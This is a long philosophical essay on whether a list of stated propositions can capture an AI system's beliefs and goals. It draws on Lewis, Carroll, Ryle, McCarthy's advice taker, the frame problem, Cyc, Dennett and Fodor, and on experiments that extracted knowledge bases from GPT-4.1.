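# Whether an AI system's beliefs and goals can be captured by a list of the propositions it can state

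## What a complete list of beliefs would be

People mostly describe one another's minds with sentences such as "Ruth believes that it will rain," "she wants to stay dry," and "she fears that the bus will be late." Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any list of such sentences, however long, could describe a mind completely. The disagreement became practical with the arrival of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone who wants to know what such a program takes to be true, or which goals it pursues, usually starts by reading the many sentences it produces.

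The position in dispute, the list claim, is that a list of the propositions a system can state, each marked as believed, wanted and so on, fully captures the system's beliefs, goals and similar states. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what "proposition", "can state" and "captures" mean.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, fears and intentions intentional states because they are about something, not because they are deliberate. An intentional state described as a relation to a proposition is a propositional attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Belief* (2006), gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. If Ruth believes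 that it will rain today and her neighbour hopes that it will, the proposition is the same but the attitudes differ, so a list of propositions without attitudes would be of little use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point with the example of a machine that believes a war has broken out, which is in a very different state from a machine that has the war as its goal.

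A single belief seldom determines what someone does. Ruth's belief about the rain leads her to pick up an umbrella only because she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and does not want to get wet. Someone who likes getting wet can share her belief and leave the umbrella at home.

Beliefs also come in degrees. The usual scale runs from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true, and bets are the usual way to measure where a belief falls on it. If Ruth thinks rain is three times as likely as no rain, she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, and her degree of belief, or credence, is 0.75. The holder of one ticket in a large fair lottery may put her chance of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the matter as open, while flatly believing, with less confidence, that her son is at school.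 Some philosophers think this state of mind is reasonable. If it is, believing something is not just a matter of having a high enough credence in it, and a list of credences does not settle which propositions should be marked "believed".

At eight in the morning Ruth looks at the clouds and thinks that it is going to rain. Her belief is then occurrent, meaning active at that moment. At ten she is arguing about a budget and isn't thinking about the weather, but she still believes that it will rain and would say so if a colleague asked. Her belief is now dispositional, meaning that she holds it while it is inactive. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also uses the word "standing".) Nearly everything a person believes is dispositional at any given moment, so a list of only Ruth's occurrent beliefs would omit almost everything she believes.

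In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a format for the entries, which Chalmers revives for machines. Lewis imagined interpreting a man named Karl using complete knowledge of him as a physical system. Each entry would give the attitude, its degree, the time, and a sentence together with the context that fixes what the sentence expresses. One of Ruth's entries would read: Ruth believes, to degree 0.75, at eight on Tuesday morning, the proposition that "It will rain today" expresses when someone says it in Leeds that day. The context is needed because "today" refers to different days depending on when it is said. Lewis allowed the sentence to belong either to Karl's language or to the interpreter's, which is an important choice.

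### Three lists

Suppose an interviewer questions Ruth for a week and writes down every answer. The result is her *stated list*, which contains only what she does state when asked. It omits anything the interviewer forgot to ask and anything Ruth kept private. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong, but never said so, had a belief that was on no stated list. The list claim is therefore false for stated lists, at least for people.

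This objection does not apply to a claim about what a system would state in a better interview. The *elicitable list* contains what a system would state under ideal questioning, with every relevant question, unlimited time, full understanding and no motive to conceal. It includes the Muscovite's opinion. The questioning must also reveal existing beliefs without creating new ones, though this restriction is hard to state exactly. If Ruth is asked whether 245 and 382 make 627, she will do the sum and say yes, but it is doubtful that she believed it before she was asked.

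The *expressible list* drops the requirement that the system do the talking. It contains whatever any sentence of any human language could say about the system's intentional states, whoever utters the sentence. A dog barks up a tree into which a squirrel has just run. The dog states nothing and would state nothing under any questioning, so its other two lists are empty, but an onlooker can write down that the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree. (The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted even this, on the ground that a dog has no concept of a tree remotely like a human one.)

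The list claim is strongest when made about the stated list and weakest when made about the expressible list. An objection that defeats the weakest version therefore defeats all three, while an objection to a stronger version may not affect the weakest. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. Better questioning would not obviously help, because the person is already answering sincerely. An observer can still describe the pattern of reactions in plain English, so the case counts against the elicitable list but not against the expressible list. A state whose content no sentence fits would be missing from all three lists. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously, and suggests that a log of a machine's attitudes may need new notation for propositions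 that neither its language nor ours can express.

### What "captured" could mean

A list could capture Ruth in the sense that it *names* every state she is in, as a library catalogue has an entry for every book.

A complete list of a person's beliefs and desires is different from a list that predicts her behaviour. Three entries about rain, umbrellas and getting wet can predict quite well whether she will take an umbrella this morning, but they leave out the rest of her mind. A list could also include every one of her beliefs and desires and still not settle whether she will put the relevant ones together before her bus arrives.

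In the most demanding sense, a complete list would supply everything a system needs to have the beliefs and goals on it. A sheet of paper with all of Ruth's entries on it does not believe that it will rain. A defender of the list will reply that something must also use the list. But then the critic can ask whether the way of using the list is itself on the list, and if it is not, the list did not supply everything.

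People arguing about lists can easily switch from one sense of a complete list to another. A proof that no list could supply Ruth's understanding of rain would not show that no list could name all her beliefs. Similarly, a list that predicted her perfectly might still supply none of her beliefs.

There are six ways in which a list might fall short:

1. There may be too many beliefs to list, since anyone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.
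2. A list may not apply itself: a rule about when to carry an umbrella moves nobody to carry one, and a further rule about how to use the first needs applying in its turn.
3. Beliefs may rely on abilities that are not beliefs, such as knowing how to open an umbrella, a stock of capacities that the philosopher John Searle called the Background.
4. Some contents may fit no sentence, as perhaps with the exact grey of the sky that made Ruth think of rain.
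5. A system may have states that it cannot report, however honestly it answers.
6. There may be no definite fact about what a system believes, as with a small child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor" and only half understands it.

These cases raise different problems for a complete list. If there are endlessly many beliefs, no one can write them all out, though ideal questioning could still draw out any particular one. A list can easily mention Ruth's skill with umbrellas, so reliance on abilities mainly threatens the hope that the list also supplies her states. For the child who half understands, the problem is that the label "believes" is too sharp, not that an entry is missing. Schwitzgebel says much the same of a person whose conduct contradicts what they avow, and he calls such a belief "in-between".

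### Why language models make the claim tempting

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. They usually then train it further by rewarding good answers. After training, the weights stay fixed. *Epistemic Twins* (Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained model as billions of numeric weights whose interaction is largely inscrutable.

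When a user types a prompt, such as a question about whether to pack an umbrella for Bergen, the program converts it into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate results are called activations, and unlike the weights, they differ from text to text. The computation ends with a probability for each candidate next word or part of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next. The text it adds is the output. Many recent models first write out their reasoning, such as a passage about autumn weather in Norway, and then compute the answer from a text that includes it. This reasoning is called a chain of thought.

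Chalmers applies the older distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes to a model's weights and activations. The weights encode any dispositional attitudes the model has, and the activations contain any occurrent ones. The model's inputs and outputs are sentences, but its weights and activations are not, at least on their face.

A model's output looks like the beginnings of a complete list of its beliefs and goals, partly because it is already in sentences. When a person glances at the sky and reaches for an umbrella, an observer has to put the belief behind those movements into words. A model's output often states the attitude as well, in words like "probably" or "the goal is". For this reason Chalmers, who proposes a system of "thought logging" that would record an AI system's attitudes over time, calls chains of thought "pre-interpreted". A model that only produces text also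 does very little besides stating things, so there seems to be hardly any other behaviour for a list to miss. It can also be asked a million questions, far more than an interviewer could ask a person.

A model's producing a sentence does not show that it believes what the sentence says. A model asked for a ghost story, for example, will produce many assertions about ghosts. Chalmers himself warns that chains of thought are often inaccurate about the process that led to the answer and probably leave out important attitudes.

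### A list of 100 million statements

A large list of propositions stated by an AI system already exists. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set out to write down the factual knowledge, "or beliefs", of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They first prompted the model for statements about the engineer Vannevar Bush, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. They then prompted it in the same way about each new named thing among the objects, and continued for ten rounds. The process took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million things. In an automated check of 1,000 statements against web searches, 75.5% came out true and 19.5% false.

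Beliefs can be false, so the false statements do not by themselves make this a bad list of beliefs. It is harder to tell which statements correspond to something lasting in the model and which the model made up on the spot. The list also omits goals and degrees of belief, and it ends where it does because its makers stopped after the tenth round.

One way to test such a list is to compile it again. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) did this on a small scale in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, running GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, ten times on each of three topics with its randomness setting at zero. The lists were similar in length, but their contents differed. For ancient Babylon, on average only a third of the names produced by either of two runs appeared in both. For companies in the German stock index, about half did. Some of the differences were only in wording ("Marduk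 Temple" in one run, "Temple of Marduk" in another), and agreement rose to between 58% and 69% when close matches in meaning were counted. Well-known people and places recurred more reliably than obscure ones. Other models never finished their lists, but this need not mean that they had endless beliefs. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was still running after 96 hours and had produced 2.5 million statements, most of them invented. A model called Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to a Babylonian name, and each longer version counted as a new item.

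I would be a mistake to treat any one run as the list of what a model believes.

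## Rules that do not apply themselves, and programs built as lists of facts (1895 to the 2020s)

Even if a model produced the same list of propositions on every run, we would still not know what it does with them. Lewis Carroll, the logician and author of *Alice in Wonderland*, presented this difficulty in a three-page dialogue in 1895. Engineers ran into a similar one about sixty years later, when they tried to build programs out of facts.

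### Achilles's notebook

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has a tortoise dictate three sentences to the Greek hero Achilles, who copies them into a notebook. They come from the first proof in Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

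The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants this once Achilles has written it in his notebook as C. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. But "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true" is another conditional, and the Tortoise might fail to see that it is true. He grants it once Achilles has written it down as D, but still does not accept Z. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

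Every line Achilles adds is true, and none of them helps. A and B were already enough to prove Z, but the Tortoise refuses to make the inference from premises to conclusion. The inference Achilles wants follows modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude Q from P and "if P then Q". Written as a premise, the rule becomes "if P, and if P then Q, then Q". This is just a longer "if ... then" sentence, so getting Q from it takes modus ponens again. The regress stops only when somebody draws the conclusion, which is different from agreeing to one more sentence.

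Carroll attached no moral to the story. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report no reply from his lifetime, though logicians had responded immediately to an earlier puzzle of his.

### The player who knows every maxim

Half a century later, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle took up the puzzle in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them, but he may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot work out how to follow it. People have made a similar complaint about language models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Ryle makes the same point by retelling Carroll's dialogue with a dull pupil, who learns every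 conditional his teacher supplies and still "fails to reason".

Ryle argues against the view that an action is intelligent because the person first considers a proposition about how to do it. People can consider propositions stupidly, for instance by dwelling on the wrong maxim, so the considering must itself be intelligent. On this view, that requires an earlier act of considering, which requires another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world in which no one has any money and everyone hopes to borrow some. He adds that even when a player considers the right maxim, something must turn that thought into a movement of the hand. Whatever does this must both understand the maxim and move the hand, and if understanding and moving are as separate as the view supposes, the same gap reappears within it.

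Even so, Ryle says it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Logicians extract their formulas from arguments people already make well, and a person can argue well without having heard of the formulas.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, put more weight on what skilled people cannot say. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a friend's face among thousands, for example, but usually cannot say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* gives the rule by which cyclists stay upright: for a given angle of imbalance, steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule under any questioning, and people who learn it from a book still fall off. The cyclist's inability to state the rule counts against the elicitable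 list, which contains only what she would state herself. It does not count against the expressible list, because Polanyi stated the rule in one sentence.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

For decades most philosophers took Ryle to have shown that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs his regress argument from three assumptions: that doing something employs knowledge of how to do it, that knowing how consists in knowing some proposition, and that employing knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating it. Contemplating is itself something one does, so it employs further knowledge how, which requires further contemplation, and so on without end.

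The assumption about contemplation is doubtful. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door acts on the knowledge that the door opens that way, without formulating the thought. If knowledge can guide action like this, the regress never starts. Ryle's defenders can answer that using knowledge takes know-how, even without contemplation. But using know-how would presumably take further know-how, so Ryle's own view would face a regress too.

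Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it under a "practical mode of presentation". They need the second condition because someone can know such a proposition without knowing how to act on it. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner believes it and now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but still can't swim.

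Critics have found practical modes of presentation obscure, or suspected that they are know-how under another name. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) thinks that knowledge of a fact bears directly on action and is not inherently contemplative. He also suggested that the beginner has the wrong proposition and needs to know that this is a way to swim given their present physical state. Ephraim Glick gives a counterexample in which Mary, a skilled swimmer, forgets how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that she can swim that way in her present physical state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into a pool. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) argues that practical modes do not solve the problem either.

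Carlotta Pavese's proposal, perhaps the most concrete, models a practical way of thinking on a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular machine can carry out. Similarly, a person who represents swimming practically breaks it into parts she can perform. This makes the idea much less mysterious, but abilities become fundamental again, because an instruction is practical only for a system that can already execute it. Some of Ryle's defenders reject the terms of the whole discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that talk of propositional attitude states or mental representations begs the question against him.

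Whether Stanley and Williamson or Ryle is right matters little for the list claim. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Hannah's list has an entry saying that she knows, practically, of a certain way that it is a way for her to ride. Ruth can read that entry and believe it without getting any closer to being able to ride. If Ryle is right, an observer can still write down that Hannah knows how to ride and, in principle, why she stays up. Either way, a list can name her skill without supplying it, and something still has to use the list. This is a weaker claim than saying that the list is missing a belief, since nobody has identified a belief that Achilles holds and has left out of his notebook.

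How much of a mind this "something" has to be is a separate question. If a trivial mechanism is enough, a list could still supply nearly all of a mind.

### Walking to the car

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1960). People would improve it by telling it things rather than reprogramming it. McCarthy suggested that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it.

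His example is a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The advice taker starts from sixteen premises written in logical notation, including `at(I, desk)`, `at(car, home)`, `walkable(home)` and `want(at(I, airport))`.

Some of the premises are general rules. One is that if an area x is walkable, y and z are both in it, and I am at y, then I can walk from y to z. With "home" substituted for x, "desk" for y and "car" for z, it follows that I can walk from the desk to the car. A similar rule covers driving from home to the airport within the county. Another premise chains actions together, so if walking gets me to the car and driving gets me from there to the airport, doing both in order gets me to the airport. A final premise links wanting to doing, and the program deduces `do(go(desk,car,walking))`. The program carries out any command it deduces.

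McCarthy's design deals with the Tortoise in the only way available, by putting modus ponens in the program instead of among the sixteen premises. The program applies it through what McCarthy calls the immediate deduction routine, which takes premises and writes down what follows. The part of the program that uses the list can therefore be quite simple, at least for this job. McCarthy said that the program's intelligence, "if any", would lie in the procedures that choose which premises to give the routine, not in the routine itself. Those procedures are needed because running the routine on everything the program knows would take too long.

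In the discussion that followed, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked this point and said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He doubted that any program, even one with countless millions of facts in memory, could sort them into relevant and irrelevant for any given problem. He also did not believe that the conclusion followed from the premises, which never mentioned the time, the distance or the speed of the car. The man might, for example, find it cheaper to take a taxi, or he might cancel his flight.

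McCarthy replied that he had meant to isolate a kind of reasoning, not to solve a practical problem, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale. He also explained why he had not given the program the fact that one can drive from home to the airport. With n places in the county there are n(n−1)/2 such facts, one for each pair, so a thousand places would require 499,500 sentences. Nobody memorizes that many. People know something more general and work out the rest. This is a good reply, but it means that how much a list of beliefs covers depends on what its user can derive from it as well as on what it contains.

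### What stays the same

In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named a further difficulty, the frame problem. Suppose the man in the airport example has driven there. The advice taker has a rule that someone who has gone to a place is then at that place, so it can conclude that he is at the airport. It can't conclude that his desk is still at home, because no premise states that driving leaves desks where they were. If the program assumes that nothing else has changed, it can locate the desk, but it also wrongly concludes that the car is still at home, because the rule about going changes only the driver's location.

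An obvious remedy is to add the missing sentences, such as "driving moves the car," "driving does not move the desk" and "driving does not repaint the house." With 50 kinds of action and 200 kinds of fact that might change, a complete set could need up to 10,000 sentences, nearly all of them about facts that an action leaves unchanged.

Logicians tried a general default instead, that everything stays as it was unless an action changes it. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that this default does not settle what happens when someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. It permits the expected outcome, in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies, but it equally permits one in which the gun unloads for no reason during the wait and the victim lives. By the early 1990s Raymond Reiter and others had found formulations that avoid this ambiguity without requiring a huge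 number of sentences, provided that someone can specify in advance what each action changes.

That proviso does not resolve Bar-Hillel's worry, which philosophers also came to call the "frame problem". The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. Its designers build a successor that works through the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The next model sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, but it stays outside the room because it is occupied with setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones.

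Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent philosophical critic of early AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that such trouble was to be expected because everyday understanding is not a store of facts. Which facts matter depends on the situation. A program that uses rules to recognise the situation needs further rules to determine which of its features are relevant, and so on. He thought people escape this regress because they are already in situations, with bodies, habits and concerns. He later gave the example of a chair, which can't be identified by a description of wood and legs because it is something for sitting on, and that depends on how people tire, which way their knees bend, and what they do at tables.

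Dreyfus's regress argument proves about as much as Ryle's did. If selecting the relevant facts cannot depend on an endless series of rules, something other than a rule on the list has to do some of the selecting. (Searle later argued similarly that beliefs rest on abilities that are not beliefs.) Dreyfus also made the stronger claim that only someone with bodily skills and familiarity with a culture could select the relevant facts, but for that he relied on descriptions of human experience and the disappointing record of the programs of his day.

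### Asking the experts

Some engineers did not try to give their programs common sense. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, each worked in one narrow field, using if-then rules that programmers drew from interviews with specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program, had several hundred rules about infections. In a 1979 evaluation on written cases, outside specialists rated 65% of its treatment recommendations acceptable, while none of the faculty specialists in the comparison scored above 62.5%.

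The interviews took the most time. An expert would state a rule with confidence, the program would apply it and get a case wrong, and the expert would then remember an exception. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought the interviewers were looking for rules that experts no longer followed. In their view, beginners follow rules, and an expert pressed for rules falls back on the ones he learned as a beginner.

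An experiment that Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky published in 1980 complicates this. They compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set came from interviews with a plant pathologist, and the other from a program that generalised from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new cases, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules about 98%. Both sets were lists of explicit rules, so rules good enough for accurate diagnosis could be written down, even though the pathologist had been unable to supply them in interviews.

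### Cyc

In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat said that around 1983 he had noticed a lack of common sense blocking progress in almost every branch of AI. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd set out to write common sense down. Their project, named Cyc from "encyclopedic", became the longest attempt anyone has made to do so.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, describes the plan as priming a pump. People would write about a million axioms by hand, and from the mid-1990s the program would know enough to gather more by reading and learning. He gave the plan little chance of success but saw no alternative. The axioms stated facts too obvious for any encyclopedia to mention, such as that nobody eats while asleep, that you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a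 table. By 1995, after a person-century of work, the team had entered roughly a million axioms, using about 100,000 basic concepts.

Lenat warned against taking the count seriously, for much the same reason as McCarthy. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, with rules such as "Surgeons are doctors". It didn't need another million rules like "Surgeons are rarely masons", because a single assertion that occupations mostly don't overlap covered them all.

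The entries needed a good deal of supporting structure. Some assertions hold only in certain situations: a person's heart is visible during heart surgery, and noses are not visible in total darkness. The team therefore assigned each assertion to the contexts in which it holds, such as a wedding, a drive, or a story with vampires in it. At first they also gave each assertion a numerical certainty, but they stopped because dozens of people were making up decimals that none of them knew. Instead, they treated assertions as true by default and added further assertions to record that one was less likely than another. A sentence such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" was awkward to express in a simple format of named slots, so they moved to a richer logic. Richer logics are slower to reason in, and to get both expressiveness and efficiency the team gave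 up the guarantee that Cyc would find everything that followed from its entries. Like the Tortoise, Cyc could therefore have all the premises and not reach the conclusion, though the cause was lack of time rather than refusal.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, still treat the conflict between expressiveness and speed as the drawback of this approach, and say that Cyc's developers have found ways around it. They value the approach because such a program can show every step behind an answer and the source of each fact it used. They recommend combining it with a language model.

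The pump was supposed to start in the 1990s. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was bringing Cyc to market. Among other things, it was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Opinions of the project differ widely. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, says that techniques rooted in it have touched most people's lives. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world, and admired Cyc as an experiment, but he never managed to use it. Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*, says the project produced 30 million rules using $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence that this led to general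 intelligence. According to Liu, the known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other firms also sold, and Cyc never performed on public benchmarks. The company's secrecy makes it hard to check its claims or establish what went wrong.

Dreyfus had expected such projects to fail, so the outcome is some evidence for his view, though not much, because someone who thought common sense was an enormous list could also have expected 2,000 person-years to fall short. The entries might have been too few or the wrong ones, or the reasoning too slow to use them. The outcome is stronger evidence against the idea that Cyc would take over the learning once it had enough axioms, since it ended up with thirty times the million in Lenat's plan and still did not. Defenders of lists can also draw some support from Cyc, because its staff put into sentences an extraordinary number of things that people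 believe but have never said.

Lenat had argued that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", or in the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". He thought a program would need some knowledge of police and demonstrators. Other researchers later turned such pairs into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019, language models with some extra training on similar sentences were getting more than 90% of them right, although nobody had written axioms about the police for them to use.

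## Beliefs and goals that are written down nowhere: Dennett, Fodor and the connectionists (1971 to 1990)

Most people who can work out what "they" means in Lenat's sentence believe that the police sometimes fear violence, though few could say when they learned it. Their brains may contain no sentence to that effect, but Dennett argued from 1971 on that something can have a belief without storing it as a sentence anywhere.

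### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. She could trace the physical events inside the machine, which Dennett calls the physical stance. She could also follow the program's instructions and assume the machine will run as designed, which he calls the design stance. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in these ways. But she can still work out the best move for a player who has the computer's information and wants to win, and expect the computer to make that move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. A player who takes it says things like "it wants my bishop and thinks I haven't noticed."

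An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A mouse is an example. If it can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, even people who know nothing about mouse brains expect it to go for the cheese. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the predictions come out the same whether we talk of beliefs or of stored information, not that such systems "really" have beliefs. Dennett (1981) went further in *Brainstorms*, a collection first published in 1978. He proposed that the only thing two believers that snow is white must have in common is that attributing this belief to them helps to predict their behaviour. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism, and some now apply them to language models.

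The method works only if the observer assumes that the system is rational. A mouse that believed there was a cat on the left, but drew no conclusions from this, might walk left anyway. The observer can credit the mouse with the belief "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left", or with a rule that takes it straight from seeing the cat to the conclusion that it had better not go left. Both lead to the same predictions, so the mouse's behaviour does not settle whether the conditional belongs on a list of its beliefs. Dennett adds, citing Carroll's Tortoise, that the observer cannot turn every rule into a belief.

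Assuming that a system is rational also leaves its rationality unexplained. Dennett compares the assumption to a loan that theorists of the mind must eventually repay by describing a mechanism that produces rational behavior and is not itself assumed to be rational.

The same behaviour can also fit two attributions of belief equally well. Dennett describes Sam, a reputable art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are poor and be acting out of loyalty, or his love for his son may make him think they are good. If he is only being loyal, he will never admit it, so nothing he says or does will tell the two cases apart. Dennett came to doubt the common intuition that Sam must still have one belief or the other.

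### Zebras and the queen

If brains stored beliefs as sentences, a neurologist who could read them might settle Sam's case. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that brains do contain something like sentences, in an inner code that people are born with. On this hypothesis, Ruth believes that it will rain because her brain holds a formula that means "it will rain", and the formula plays the role of a belief. If she wanted rain, the same formula would play a different role. Fodor's main argument was that the best psychology of the day explained deciding, learning and perceiving as computation, and that computation needs representations to work on.

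Dennett agreed that brains represent things but thought Fodor had tied belief too closely to explicit formulas. He gave two examples in "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Fodor's book.

One of Dennett's examples is the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. He expected his readers to have believed this for years, though it had probably never occurred to them before. They were not born believing it, so they must have come to believe it by the age of, say, fifteen. But it is hard to imagine a child forming a hypothesis about zebras and overcoats and confirming it, even unconsciously, or deducing it in idle moments from other things she knew.

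The other example came from a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". According to Dennett, the designer was describing something that emerged from all the program's computations together.

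Anyone who has the zebra belief will state it when asked, so it belongs on the list that ideal questioning would produce, even if no brain contains it as a sentence. The chess program could not have described how it used its queen, but its designer did so in nine words, so that tendency belongs on the expressible list if it counts as a belief at all. The examples cast doubt on the idea that the list already exists inside the system, but neither shows that a belief can be missing from every list.

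### A core of beliefs and what follows from it

Defenders of stored sentences can reply to the zebra example that a brain might store a finite core of beliefs and derive the rest when it needs them, much as McCarthy's program could work out journeys instead of storing every pair of places. Someone who has stored that zebras are animals, that overcoats are clothes and that wild animals do not wear clothes can quickly infer that wild zebras do not wear overcoats. On this view, the zebra belief is tacit, meaning that a person has it without ever having formulated or stored it. The philosopher Hartry Field gave a reply of this kind in 1978, and William Lycan examined how to make it precise in 1986.

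The core might have to be large. In his 1975 essay "Brain Writing and Mind Reading", Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for great intelligence. (Cyc eventually passed both figures.) Dennett thought these figures were far too low to cover everything a person believes. He believed that salt is not sugar, that it is good on eggs, that tweed coats are not made of it, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. He could list over a thousand such beliefs about salt and do the same for thousands of other subjects, and the truths of arithmetic would add endlessly more.

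Dennett therefore considered adding a device to the core that retrieves stored beliefs and deduces others from them. The device must select the beliefs relevant to the matter at hand. If the information it uses to do this is also stored as sentences, it needs another device to look them up, and Carroll's regress starts again. He concluded that a brain must store at least some of its information in a form other than sentences. This conclusion is compatible with a core of stored beliefs, though, since the device that uses the core could be a mechanism that needs no instructions, like McCarthy's deduction routine.

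It is harder to say which consequences of the core a person believes. If she believes all of them, anyone who accepts Euclid's axioms believes every theorem that follows, including those nobody has proved. If she believes none of them, she lacks the zebra belief. Field answered that people believe the obvious consequences. But what is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to her students, and a long series of obvious steps can lead to a surprising result. Besides, the zebra belief follows by logic alone only if the stored rule that wild animals don't wear clothes allows no exceptions.

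Dennett thought that no boundary between all and none could be right, and he compared the search for one to a mistake about chess. Suppose poor players make an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing. It would be silly to say that they are playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. Similarly, people who fail to draw a conclusion are falling short of a standard that belief involves rather than following a more lenient one. But a defender of the core can accept that the boundary is vague, since some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

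Robert Audi questioned in 1994 whether tacit beliefs of this sort are beliefs at all. Suppose Ruth is so absorbed in the argument about the budget that she doesn't notice she is shouting. If a colleague asked whether she was talking loudly, she would immediately realise that she was, but it would be odd to say she had believed it all along. Before the question, she had only a disposition to believe it. This differs from a dispositional belief, such as her belief about the rain, which she formed at eight o'clock and has kept.

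If the zebra case is like the shouting, people have a finite number of beliefs and a readiness to form endlessly many more. That would suit Fodor's theory, because the brain would not have to store the extra ones. But the zebra case is less clear. A photographer who flies to Kenya to photograph stripes has made plans that would be foolish if zebras wore overcoats. An interpretationist will say that she already believes zebras don't wear overcoats. Audi can answer that her plans make sense as long as she doesn't believe zebras do. Both descriptions fit what she does and predict what she will say when asked.

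A person can store a sentence without believing it. In Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*, a character reads aloud from a journal that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett remembered the sentence and would have produced it if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, but he denied that he believed it. Fodor could agree, because he required a stored formula to play the right role in a person's thinking before it counted as a belief.

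### What a belief does when it causes something

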